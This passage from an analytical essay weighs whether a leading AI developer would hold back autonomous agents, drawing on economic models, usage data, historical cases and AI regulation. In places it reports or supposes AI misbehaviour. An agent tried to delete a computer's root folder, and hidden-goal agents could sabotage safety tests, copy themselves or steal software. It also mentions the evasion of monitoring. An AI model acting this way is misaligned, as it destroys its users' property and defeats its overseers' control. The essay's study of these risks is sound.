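A lead can become permanent if λ<sub>x</sub> is positive, meaning that better AI speeds up the research that improves it. Without that, the lead can still grow if use improves the technology and better technology brings more use. This happens when β × ρ is greater than λ<sub>x</sub> × λ<sub>z</sub>. If both gaps would otherwise close at 0.2 a year, the threshold is 0.04, so it is enough for β and ρ each to be slightly above 0.2.

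A shortage of hardware usually interrupts that loop but can start another, in which income pays for machines that allow more use, which improves the technology. If investment adjusts quickly, the lead grows when β × μ is greater than λ<sub>x</sub> × (λ<sub>h</sub> + μ). In Sytsma's example of a stable gap, β × μ is 0.010 and the other product is 0.015, so the gap eventually closes. In an example with much stronger learning from use, they are 0.09 and 0.02, and the gap grows.

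Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from these ranges. The gap closed in about a fifth of the runs. In 2,024 runs the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. Of those runs, 1,942 had a positive λ<sub>x</sub>. In another 80 the gap came from reinvestment in hardware, and in only two it came from the loop between use and technology.

The length of the head start hardly affected whether the lead lasted. Where investment adjusted quickly, the gap closed in 20.4% of runs after a three-month head start and in 21.6% after 24 months. A longer head start did make dominance more extreme, raising the share of 100-fold gaps from 46% to 62%. On these results, whether a lead lasts depends less on how many months ahead the leader is than on whether its advantages reinforce one another.

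Most of the divergence follows from the range chosen for λ<sub>x</sub>, so the shares should not be read as probabilities. Five-eighths of that range lies above zero, and every positive value makes the lead grow in this model. The model also assumes that AI remains under control and that a bloc can use it reliably, which removes the main reason for holding back. Even with self-reinforcing progress, the 100-fold gap took about ten years on average to appear, and a company leading by weeks does not have that long to wait for safety.

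### Leads that agents built

The leader in Sytsma's model becomes dominant by using AI as widely as it can, and restraint would stop much of that. The highest value of λ<sub>x</sub> shows the difficulty. Sytsma started from an estimate that AI software improves at a rate of about 1.4 a year, in logarithms, and assumed that automated research would make it four times as fast. Half of the improvement counts towards the technology gap, and a quarter of the speed-up survives copying:

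0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 = 0.525,

which Sytsma rounded to 0.5. The calculation assumes that only the leader has automated its research. If the leader gives that up, the 4 becomes 1 and the result is zero. If a rival then automates its own research, the same advantage belongs to the rival.

The loop between technology and use can also work in the rival's favor. If λ<sub>x</sub> and λ<sub>z</sub> are −0.2, β and ρ are 0.9, and hardware is plentiful, adding the first two equations shows that the sum of the technology and deployment gaps grows at a rate of 0.7 times its size per year, so it doubles in about a year. A leader that is 0.5 ahead in technology but has let its rival get 0.6 ahead in deployment has a sum of −0.1, which means the rival has the combined advantage and that advantage doubles about every year.

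This makes a leader's claim that it can wait partly circular. The leader cites its lead as the reason it can do without agents, but agents may have produced that lead. The examples at the start of this section set g at 1, which assumes that the leader can keep up today's pace without agents. If agents supply 30% of that pace, g falls to 0.7, and a six-month lead disappears in 20 months even if rivals never speed up. With rivals at 1.2, the lead lasts 12 months instead of 30, and with rivals at 1.5, seven and a half months instead of 12.

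Because of the agent advantage, a leader may lose some of its lead as soon as it switches its agents off. If a rival's agent does as much useful work as a tool built on a model eight months newer, a leader that was six months ahead is then effectively two months behind.

The leader would still have its chips, the models it has trained and the discoveries its agents have already made. A lead that rests mainly on computing power is therefore a better basis for restraint than an equally long one that rests on automated research, provided the leader's income still pays for new machines. According to Anthropic's figures, its research in August 2026 was less than twice as fast with AI as without, so giving up AI altogether would have left g above 0.5. Keeping the same models as tools would presumably have left it higher.

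A leader can learn more by having some research teams work without agents for a few months and comparing their progress with that of similar teams that still use them. Even this comparison would tend to overstate g, because the teams without agents would still benefit from the other teams' discoveries.

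## Pressure to use agents when no rival is close

The calculations of how long a lead lasts all assume that a rival is catching up. If the nearest rival is instead so far behind that it can't take the leader's customers or threaten its security for years, the leader gives up only the gain from using agents, V<sub>agent</sub> − V<sub>tool</sub>, by holding back. Economists have argued since the 1960s about a similar case, in which a monopolist must decide whether a better production method is worth adopting.

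### What a monopolist gains from a cheaper process

Arrow (1962) argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that a monopolist has less reason to innovate than a competitive firm. When a monopolist adopts a cheaper process, its new profit replaces the profit it was already earning, so it gains only the difference, whereas a firm that was earning no profit gains the full amount. Arrow called this "the monopolist's disincentive created by his preinvention monopoly profits", and economists now call it the *replacement effect*.

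As an invented example, suppose that customers buy 100 − p units of a service when the price is p. Each unit costs 60 to provide if staff check and carry out an AI's advice, and 50 if an agent does the work. A monopolist with a unit cost of c does best by charging a price halfway between c and 100, which earns it

((100 − c)/2)<sup>2</sup>.

At a cost of 60 it charges 80, sells 20 units and earns 400. At a cost of 50 it charges 75, sells 25 units and earns 625. The value of the cheaper process depends on who is adopting it:

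- A secure monopolist already earns 400, so it gains 225.
- An inventor entering a competitive market starts with no profit. Competition has pushed the price down to 60, so the inventor charges just under 60, sells 40 units at a margin of 10 and gains 400.
- A monopolist that would otherwise lose the market to an entrant with the same process would be left with nothing, so it gains the full 625.

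The third case comes from *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982), in which Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied to Arrow. An entrant with the process would earn only 400, because the old monopolist could still supply the service for 60 and undercut any higher price. The monopolist would earn 625 with the process, so it can outbid the entrant for the patent. According to Salant's summary of their thesis in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (1982), a monopolist has reason to outspend potential rivals even when the rivals are better at research.

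If switching to agents had a one-off cost of 300, for new safeguards and occasional accidents, the secure monopolist would stay with tools, while the other two would switch. If the cost were 200, all three would switch. A secure lead therefore weakens the incentive to use agents but does not remove it, while a threatened lead strengthens it.

Pre-emption is worth 625 only if it keeps the entrant out, and no patent covers agents in general. If the entrant gets agents anyway and both firms have a unit cost of 50, competition pushes the price down to 50 and neither makes a profit. If the leader's agents are better and lower its unit cost to 45, it can charge 50, sell 50 units and earn 250. So a threatened AI leader has a good reason to deploy agents, but a weaker one than the patent example suggests.

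The replacement effect also shrinks as agents improve:

| Unit cost with agents | Gain to a secure monopolist | Gain to an inventor in a competitive market | Gain to a monopolist that pre-empts an entrant | Secure monopolist's gain as a share of the inventor's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 225 | 400 | 625 | 56% |
| 40 | 500 | 800 | 900 | 63% |
| 20 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 75% |
| 10 | 1,625 | 2,025 | 2,025 | 80% |

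Once the cost falls to 20, the old process can't compete even when its owner sells at cost. Economists call such an innovation *drastic*. As *Product Innovation Incentives* explains, a drastic innovation earns the same profit whatever the market was like before, so a monopolist has less to gain from it only because it was already earning 400. This existing profit matters a lot when agents save 10 a unit and much less when they save 50. A company with a secure lead will find it easiest to wait while its agents are only slightly better than its tools.

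Arrow's result also fits companies that use agents in their own operations better than companies that sell them, because it concerns a cheaper way to make the same product. Agents sold to customers are more like a new product offered beside the old one, and *Product Innovation Incentives* finds that Arrow's ranking can then reverse. In its model, a monopolist that would sell both products gains more from the new one than a newcomer competing with the old one would, provided that the new product is of higher quality. Because the monopolist sets both prices, it doesn't have to compete with its own older product for customers.

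The replacement effect does even less to reduce the pressure on a state than on a secure company. If the state provides the service at cost, its benefit is its citizens' surplus, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. In the example, that surplus rises from 800 to 1,250 when the cost falls from 60 to 50. The gain of 450 is twice the secure company's, because the state has no monopoly profit to protect.

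### The quiet life

Some monopolists may forgo even the 225. The British economist John Hicks wrote in 1935 that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". Managers who fit his description would rather avoid reorganising departments and answering for accidents than earn a little more. Switching can also interrupt existing sales, which a newcomer doesn't have. If the monopolist loses a tenth of a year's sales while it reorganises, it gives up 40 in profit.

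*Competition and Innovation* (2005), by Philippe Aghion, Nick Bloom and colleagues, is the best-known empirical study of how competition affects innovation. It compares British companies' patenting between 1973 and 1994 with how competitive their industries were. Patenting was highest at intermediate levels of competition and lower at both extremes. Their explanation is that evenly matched firms innovate to get ahead of each other, while a firm far behind in a very competitive industry gains little by catching up. A leader with no close rival is at the uncompetitive end, where patenting rose with competition.

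In their model, the leading firm doesn't innovate at all, because the model assumes that whenever the leader takes a step, the follower learns the previous one at no cost. The leader can therefore never be more than one step ahead. An AI leader that can widen its lead has more reason to keep going. Patents also measure invention, while restraint is often about whether to use something that already exists.

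Economists still disagree about how competition affects innovation, and Gilbert (2006) called the relationship controversial in his survey, *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*. Baker (2007), in *Beyond Schumpeter vs. Arrow*, quotes the economist Massimo Motta, who accepted that a moderate amount of competition might be best for innovation but thought the only robust conclusion was that monopoly is worse than competition. If Motta is right, a secure leader will probably be slower to field agents than a threatened one, though none of this work suggests that it would hold them back permanently.

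### Users who tire of approving

A developer without rivals still has customers who compete with each other. If two law firms buy advice from it, each could win business from the other by being the first to use agents. The developer can refuse both without putting either at a disadvantage against the other, but both will keep asking for agents.

Users also ask for agents because approving every step is tedious. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code requests approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests, and describes "approval fatigue," in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

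Many users eventually turn off approval requests. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic's explanation is that beginners rarely need to interrupt because they check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

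The interruptions suggest that experienced users are still supervising. But about 91% of turns go uninterrupted, and the data can't show how closely anyone was watching those. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research in which people monitored automation less closely when they were busy with something else. It also notes that an agent's actions can have effects that don't appear in the code it writes, so even a careful reading of the finished code may miss them.

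The rise may have causes other than growing trust. Manual approval is the default, and some people may have disliked it from the start but taken a while to change it. People who dislike delegating may also have stopped using the product long before their 750th session. Anthropic included only people who joined after 19 September 2025 and published the results in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

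Two other measurements suggest that users will keep asking for more autonomy:

- People were involved in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. These figures come from products that other companies build on Claude. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so users will probably approve a smaller share as they hand over harder work.
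- The longest Claude Code turns, the top 0.1%, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew steadily, without jumping when a new model came out, so better models can't be the whole explanation. The longest turns then became somewhat shorter as many new users arrived, and the typical turn still lasted only about 45 seconds.

If habits alone can lengthen the agent's turns, a leader that stopped improving its models would still hear from users who wanted fewer interruptions. These users also spend a lot of time with the product, as a later analysis by Anthropic put average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week.

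The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic advises policymakers against requiring approval of every action, because this adds friction without necessarily adding safety. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits from this advice, but the 93% acceptance rate gives the advice some support. One compromise is to require approval only for irreversible actions. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions it sampled were irreversible, so a user who would have faced 1,000 requests would face about eight. However, the product would then be an agent, and a leader committed to tools would have given up its restraint only to reduce the number of approval requests.

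### Staff who want faster work

A developer's own employees want agents for much the same reasons. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they reported using Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and a productivity gain of 50%, up from 20%. They estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. That is about 16% of all their work, and it included data dashboards, documentation and experiments that nobody would have had time for. Tasks they wouldn't have enjoyed doing themselves made up 44% of their work with Claude.

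None of these benefits depends on having a competitor. A leader's staff would notice at once if they lost their agents, because they would have to drop projects and go back to doing the tedious parts of the job.

More than half of them, though, said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. They mostly kept high-level design for themselves, and one reported being less likely to use Claude for more exciting tasks. Some worried about losing the skills they needed to check its output. The figures are self-reported, and Anthropic acknowledges METR's finding that experienced programmers overestimated how much AI had helped them.

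Even so, staff have been letting Claude do more without their input. Over the six months before the survey, the number of actions Claude Code took before needing human input rose from about 10 to about 20. Between August and December 2025, staff cut their interventions from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. One engineer compared the change to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes and now every day, following whatever it suggests. Like the driver in Karnofsky's example, this engineer can still reject the route but seldom does. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* predicts that people will check a tool less as they trust it more.

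A long lead gives management somewhat more power to refuse staff who want to use agents. If every other developer is a year behind, an employee who wants to work with the best agents has nowhere better to go. Staff can still argue for access internally, and the people who would have to enforce the restriction are often the most frustrated by it.

### Delayed medicine

A leader that could speed up medical research with agents has a moral reason to use them. Suppose a disease kills 100,000 people a year and a treatment would save all of them. If agents would deliver the treatment six months sooner, holding them back would lead to 50,000 more deaths. If most of the delay comes from clinical trials, and having people approve the design work adds only a week, holding them back would lead to about 1,900 more deaths. That is still a terrible loss, but the number of deaths depends heavily on which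 step the agents would speed up.

Those deaths have to be weighed against the ones that restraint might prevent. Counting lives alone, waiting is justified if

reduction in the chance of disaster × deaths in the disaster > lives lost to the delay.

With 50,000 lives lost to the delay, the answer depends heavily on the disaster the leader fears:

| Deaths in the disaster | Reduction in its chance that would justify the delay |
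|---|---|
| 8 billion | More than 1 in 160,000 |
| 1 million | More than 5% |
| 10,000 | No reduction is enough |

The medical argument will therefore seem weak to someone who believes that agents could kill everyone, and overwhelming to someone who expects nothing worse than serious industrial accidents. They would disagree mostly about the size and likelihood of the disaster, not about the value of patients' lives. The calculation also assumes that waiting reduces the risk. A leader that postpones its agents without using the time to make them safer would lose the patients those agents could have saved, and might face the same danger later.

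Unlike the threat of displacement, this pressure grows as the lead gets longer. If a rival is a month behind, patients will soon get the treatment from somebody else, but if nobody else can produce it for five years, the leader becomes responsible for the whole delay.

A leader could restrict agents selectively, allowing narrow ones in drug research, as Aguirre's proposal would, and keeping people in the loop elsewhere. Outsiders could also judge its sincerity by where it uses agents first. If a company justifies agents by saying they will save patients but uses them first in advertising, it is probably responding to some other pressure, such as investors who want a return.

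### Developers who reduce agency

The argument that people want results more than advice assumes that agents deliver results. When they don't, the same wish pushes developers away from using agents. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM, each from a different product team, about the agents they were building for users. They asked each developer to rank five risks and then, for one that the team had tried to reduce, to list its causes, possible consequences and the controls against both.

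Many of those controls made the product less of an agent:

| What developers limited | How many described it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | 15 of 35 | Replacing a flexible agent with a predefined workflow |
| Access to tools and surroundings | 8 of 35 | Giving the agent only tools with a narrow, specific purpose |
| Autonomy | 7 of 35 | Asking the user to confirm before the agent deletes something |
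| Difficulty of goals | 5 of 35 | Restricting the agent to easier problems |

They had practical reasons. Cybersecurity staff had caught one team's agent trying to find and delete a computer's root folder, which contains everything else on the machine. Another developer had replaced a keyword search with an agent that wrote its own database queries, and found the agent more adaptable but its results less repeatable. Nineteen of the 35 worried about inaccuracy, because an early mistake can spoil every later step.

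Developers saw drawbacks to these limits. Twelve described a trade-off between reducing risk and the agent's performance, and one said of the agent's tools that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". Twenty-two mentioned the extra engineering work the limits required. Lee and colleagues conclude that companies make products more agentic, which creates new risks, and then reduce those risks by making the products less agentic.

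The interviews are good evidence that developers sometimes resist pressure to use agents, even at a company with plenty of competitors. They are weaker evidence that a leader would keep its agents switched off, because these teams were still building agents and adjusting how much freedom the agents had. The teams paid most attention to risks that threatened the product's quality, its adoption by users or its compliance with the law, and much less to wider harms such as lost jobs. Better technology would remove much of this motive for restraint. One developer already treated invented tool calls as a minor concern because, in that developer's experience, larger models no longer made them.

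For now, the available controls are often unreliable. Seventeen developers complained that the controls were inconsistent, partly because many are AI models that check other AI models. Restraint makes commercial sense when restricting an agent is the only dependable way to make it safe. This reason for a leader to hold back should weaken as the controls improve.

Lee and colleagues recruited people at one company who had already worked on such risks, so developers elsewhere may be less cautious. The counts also include only what people mentioned in an hour's conversation, so they don't show how common each practice is.

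### The Manhattan Project after 1944

The United States began building an atomic bomb largely because scientists feared that Germany would get one first. In late November 1944, an American intelligence mission called Alsos found the papers of German physicists in Strasbourg. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb.

Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, testified in 1954 that his staff had never worked harder than in the period after Germany surrendered in May 1945. They tested an atomic bomb that July, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August.

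Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, left the Manhattan Project in December 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its own bomb program. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to quit the project for reasons of conscience. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat recalled asking colleagues why they stayed. The most common reason was scientific curiosity. These scientists wanted to know whether their calculations were right and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others hoped to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared that leaving would hurt their careers.

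The project's cost added to the pressure. It was approaching $2 billion, and in March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the government's war mobilisation office, warned President Roosevelt to expect relentless investigation if the project failed. A leader that has spent heavily on agents could likewise have to justify the spending, even after the rival that prompted it has dropped out.

The case shows that a programme can continue, and even speed up, after the threat that justified it has gone. Two of the motives Rotblat described have close parallels in AI, where researchers are also curious about what their systems can do and leaders also hope to save lives. But we can't tell from one example how often this happens, and wartime secrecy makes this example unusual. Most of the project's workers didn't know they were building a bomb, let alone what Goudsmit had found, so we can infer little from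 their staying about what informed people would choose.

The United States was also still fighting Japan, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. Rotblat recalled General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, so the American lead was about four years, but nobody in 1944 could be sure of that. The project is therefore a better example of a leader finding new reasons to continue than of one continuing with no rival at all.

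## Deciding what to hold back: training, internal use or release

A leader that resists pressure from its customers, its staff and its own ambitions still has to choose what to hold back. It can decline to train its models for long tasks. It can also train them but keep the agents switched off, use the agents only for its own work, or release them to a few selected customers.

### Four places to stop

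The times in this table are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Where the leader stops | What it gives up | Risks that remain | Time to field agents more widely | What an outsider could verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training for agency | The agents' work, and whatever the training would have added to the model's intelligence | Someone else may turn the model into an agent | Probably months, or days if a simple loop is enough | Very little without training records |
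| Trained but not used | The agents' work | Accidents in training and tests, theft, temptation | Days or weeks | Very little without computer logs |
| Internal use only | Sales of agents | The same, plus sabotage and rapid progress that outsiders can't see | Weeks, to add safeguards for customers | That nothing is on sale, but not what happens inside |
| Selected customers | Sales to everyone else | The same, plus misuse and copying by customers | Days | How the product behaves, and roughly who has it |

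Declining to train for agency gives up the most, because the leader also loses the chance to study agents. It might build something like Bengio's Scientist AI instead. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether the leader had trained for agency. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that countries agreeing to restrict the size of new training runs would need verification measures to be sure that both sides complied. Chip and electricity use can be evidence of a run's size but not its purpose, since developers can use the same chips to train a model to answer questions or to act. Evaluators could test how much a released model does without help, but those tests wouldn't cover models the leader keeps to itself.

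A leader that trains agents without putting them to work still has to run them sometimes, if only to learn what they can do. Serious incidents with agents in 2026 happened while developers were testing or training them, so withholding release does not remove the risk.

A limited release brings in some money and shows how agents behave in other people's hands. The leader can cut off access within hours if the model runs on its own computers, although it can't recall what customers have already copied from the model's answers. Other industries have rules for this stage. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how an American manufacturer can test-market a new chemical. The manufacturer must show the Environmental Protection Agency that the chemical poses no unreasonable risk, and state the maximum quantity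 it will supply and the maximum number of people it will expose. A leader could publish similar limits on the number of customers, running agents and permitted tasks. Customers would notice some breaches, so these limits would be easier to check than a promise about internal use.

### Agent capability in reserve

Keeping trained agents switched off is a compromise. With those agents in reserve, the leader can respond quickly if a rival gets close, so it can wait longer before it acts.

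The earlier formula for how long a lead lasts shows how much longer. Suppose a leader is L months ahead, wants to have m months of its lead left when its agents start work, and needs d months to field them. It must decide to do so by month

(L − m)/(r − g) − d,

where r and g are again the rival's pace and its own. With the invented values used before, a six-month lead, two months to spare and a rival gaining half a month every month, this comes to 8 − d. If the leader needs three months to field its agents, it can wait until month 5. If the agents are ready and need only half a month, it can wait until month 7.5. If it has not trained any and would need nine months, it should have started a month ago. The reserve has to stay current, however. A leader that trained its last agent two years ago may have to start again.

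*Agreements Have a Clock* calculates how the time a leader has to respond changes during a pause. In its main example, a follower that is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has halted. But if both countries pause and their computing power keeps doubling every six months, a follower that secretly restarts after two years needs only 5.74 months to catch up. A leader that takes three months to field its agents would then have less than three months to notice the restart and decide what to do, compared with nine at the start of the pause.

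In the paper, prolonging a pause requires the countries to monitor each other more closely as the response time shrinks. In its example, after 18.9 months this monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, there would be no basis for an agreement. These figures come from an invented scenario with assumed national payoffs, so the useful result is the direction of change. As the response time shrinks, a reserve that is ready enough today may be too slow in two years.

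A leader's computing power can also grow during a pause, so that it passes later milestones more quickly once it resumes, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). In that paper's model, a pause that begins before month 12.8 lowers the total risk because the laboratory then spends less time at each dangerous level. The result assumes that the danger of each advance rises only in proportion to its speed. If danger rises more steeply than that, a leader that suddenly uses a long-idle reserve of computing power could create more risk than it avoided by waiting.

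A leader that keeps agents in reserve can also study them. It can test whether they deceive their supervisors, and improve the controls before anyone depends on them. A leader with no agents can only study other people's, which may be weaker or built differently. Stix and colleagues mention that OpenAI used Voice Engine for safety research while keeping it inside the company for over a year.

The main objections arise because little separates a reserve from agents in use. Tallinn's main loop was a few lines of software, and Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a model's abilities can change without any new training. A developer may only have to give the model access to more programs, or more computing power while it works. If such changes are generally enough to turn a model into an agent, a leader that has never trained for agency has a reserve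 anyway, and its promise not to train agents is worth less than it seems. If long tasks require special training, the promise means more, but a leader that has done that training has a model that is much more valuable to a thief.

Anyone who steals or copies the model gets the capability but is not bound by the leader's decision to leave it unused. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) add in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that a stolen system might keep improving after the theft. Thieves could use it to build a better one without recruiting a team of skilled researchers, and an agent that copied itself onto the internet might not become dangerous until months or years later.

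When a trained system is held in reserve, managers are tempted to use it each time a project runs late or a customer offers more money. They don't need to budget for a long training project or even announce the decision. To make that decision harder, Stix and colleagues suggest borrowing from the controls on nuclear weapons, which require more than one person to authorise access. This would stop an impatient engineer from activating the system alone, but it wouldn't stop managers who agreed to use it.

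### The comparison with nuclear latency

Countries that could build a nuclear weapon quickly but have not are in a similar position, known as *nuclear latency*. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann argues in *Influence without Arms* that such countries can gain influence without a weapon. NSI's *Influence Without Arms* (2025), a summary of the research, says that adversaries are more likely to adopt favourable policies towards states that have the capability and show restraint. States actively pursuing a weapon often meet entrenched opposition instead, and risk preventive strikes on their facilities. However, *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the chapter that sets out the theory, describes latency as a path to security "rife with obstacles".

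A less favourable statistical study, described by the Rising Powers Initiative, compared measures of latency with the outcomes of military disputes and negotiations. It found that latency made states more likely to be coerced and didn't deter others. Because the evidence is divided, a leader shouldn't count on its reserve to frighten rivals into waiting. Fuhrmann's findings suggest that the reserve works better if rivals believe the leader will keep holding it back, which is hard to believe when they can't see inside the laboratory.

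The economist Thomas Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, worried about many countries being in this position. In an excerpt on the blog Marginal Revolution (2009), he imagined a dozen or more countries that had no nuclear weapons but planned to rebuild them at once, and had picked out targets in case they had to destroy someone else's facilities first. "Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis", he wrote. A leader whose rivals are years behind has less to fear, because those rivals have no comparable reserve to activate. The danger would become real if they stole or copied the leader's reserve.

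The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. *AI breakout time*, a forum post from September 2026, proposes a similar rule for AI. Governments would permit a model only if even a well-funded group starting from it would need two to three years to reach gravely dangerous capabilities. The margin is meant to leave at least a year even if the forecast is badly wrong.

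The post also explains where the comparison with uranium fails. Each advance in AI speeds up the next, but having half the uranium for a bomb doesn't make the other half easier to enrich. Companies already own huge numbers of AI chips, which can help to develop better AI, whereas a bomb can't build more bombs. One difference makes AI easier to control, since a leader can delete a model's parameters and set back everyone who depended on copying its answers, though no further back than the best open-weight model.

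Holding back agents differs from holding back nuclear weapons in two further ways that matter to a leader deciding on its own. A company that leaves its agents idle loses their work every day, while a country gives up no income by not building a bomb. Building a bomb also requires a country to enrich uranium and assemble the weapon, which takes physical equipment that inspectors can look for, whereas a company might only have to change its model's permissions to start using its agents.

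### Internal deployment

*Internal deployment* means using an AI system inside the organisation that built it. Stopping at internal deployment is the most attractive option for a company that wants to protect its lead, because it keeps the agents' help with research and gives up only sales. Its reasons for keeping agents off the market may therefore have nothing to do with restraint. Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep their best systems to themselves for competitive reasons. If being first to very advanced AI would bring an insurmountable advantage, a company does better by using its agents for research than by selling them to competitors who could use or copy them.

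The result could be a feedback loop in which agents help to develop better agents, which then take over the research. Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year, so that after a year developers need only a third of the computing power for the same result. They suppose that AI raises this to ninefold. A year's normal progress would then take six months, because two threefold improvements make a ninefold one. This doubles the rate of progress, although they describe it as tripling. Tripling it would mean a 27-fold improvement each year, and a year's normal progress every four months.

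Even a doubling of research speed would greatly extend a company's lead. A company moving at twice its rival's pace gains a month on it every month, so a six-month lead becomes 18 months after a year. No laboratory has yet reported research that fast. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that Anthropic put its staff's average productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview at fourfold, but the gain for the company's research as a whole was less than twofold in August.

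Agents used inside a company may be more dangerous than the same agents used by customers. Developers often run versions without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, because those versions are more useful for research. An internal agent may also be able to read the company's code, change it and start training runs. If such an agent hid goals its developers didn't intend, it could sabotage safety tests or pass those goals on to its successor. Researchers have seen models try such things in controlled tests, but the full scenario is speculation.

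The danger that Stix and colleagues call power concentration can arise even if agents obey. If progress comes mainly from better software, a company doesn't need to build new data centres, which outsiders might notice. A few executives could then control something like an enormous workforce of experts who can't resign or report wrongdoing. In the worst case, they might use it against an elected government. This scenario is also speculative, but it matters to whether a long lead is reassuring. A leader with weak rivals faces less pressure to take risks, but it also has nobody strong enough to stop it. A promise to use agents only internally would not reduce that danger.

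### What counts as deployment

Under some definitions, a leading developer that uses its agents in its own laboratory every day has not "deployed" them. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European laws and bills and found that many define deployment broadly enough to include a developer's internal use. Kwon and Casper looked more closely at the laws meant for the most advanced models and found that they cover internal use unevenly.

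| Law or bill | What counts as deployment | How it treats purely internal use |
|---|---|---|
| VET AI Act (US bill, 2023–24 Congress) | Operating a system for internal use or for others | As deployment |
| EU AI Act | Separate terms for selling a system and "putting into service" for one's own use | Probably covered, but disputed |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Making a model available to someone else | Separate duties, including quarterly summaries of the risks |
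| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (US bill, 2025) | Releasing a system outside the developer's custody | Duty to hand over material on request, with no effective enforcement |

The EU AI Act exempts systems built and used only for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that this exemption shouldn't cover a company using agents to develop its next commercial model, but *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the law's application to internal deployment as an open question.

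The two state laws are more explicit. They require a developer to review its risk assessments when it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines "extensively". The regulator receives summaries without the test results behind them and has no independent way to check them, whereas American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site. Internal systems also change constantly. In an example from Kwon and Casper, a company assesses a system in January, then retrains it daily and connects it to new programs throughout February. By March the system may be far more capable, but if the company judged each change too small to matter, it has had nothing to report between quarterly summaries.

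### Safeguards and outside checks

*Bare Minimum Mitigations* came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and its authors include researchers from American and Chinese organisations. The paper sets two thresholds and proposes two safeguards to have in place before each is reached.

The first threshold is the point at which agents automate most internal research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues define it by a comparison: a laboratory has reached it when losing its agents would reduce its productivity more than losing half its engineers and researchers. By then, it should:

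- understand the safety-critical details of how it trains and tests its systems, without relying on AI to judge the evidence unless it has strong reason to trust that AI;
- be able to detect agents that seriously misuse its computing power, for example by starting training runs without permission.

The second is the point at which agents could improve to catastrophic capabilities quickly, perhaps within a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the computing power used to train the leading models. "Catastrophic" here means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Before reaching it, if anyone ever does, a developer should:

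- promptly tell its home government about any potentially catastrophic risks that arise from AI-accelerated research, including those from internal agents;
- have security good enough to stop both well-funded attackers and the AI systems themselves from stealing its software.

It's hard to say whether any company has passed the first threshold. Giving up AI altogether would slow Anthropic's research by less than half, according to its August figures. But losing half its researchers would probably also slow it by less than half, so either loss could be the larger one.

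Requiring people to understand how the systems work also limits what a leader gains from internal agents, because somebody still has to follow the experiments that affect safety. Security matters most to a leader that is holding agents back, since theft would undo its restraint. Clymer and colleagues warned in 2025 that most of these measures take more than two years to prepare. A leader that starts preparing only when its agents are ready will have to leave them idle or use them without adequate protection.

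Stix and colleagues propose that a team inside the company test each system before staff can use it, and that a separate board, preferably of outside experts, decide whether to allow internal use, by whom and for what. The same board could control a reserve. Its independence would depend on who can dismiss it, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that a company's owners or managers may be able to disband or overrule it.

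Charnock and colleagues list facts that a leading developer could disclose to help outsiders judge its claim to be holding back. The most useful are how long its agents run without human direction, what share of changes to its training software a human expert reviews, which uses it prohibits, and how much of its computing power goes to models working inside the company. With this information, outsiders could tell whether the developer has really held back its agents or has only stopped selling them. Outsiders can also test some of what a developer discloses. A researcher from METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

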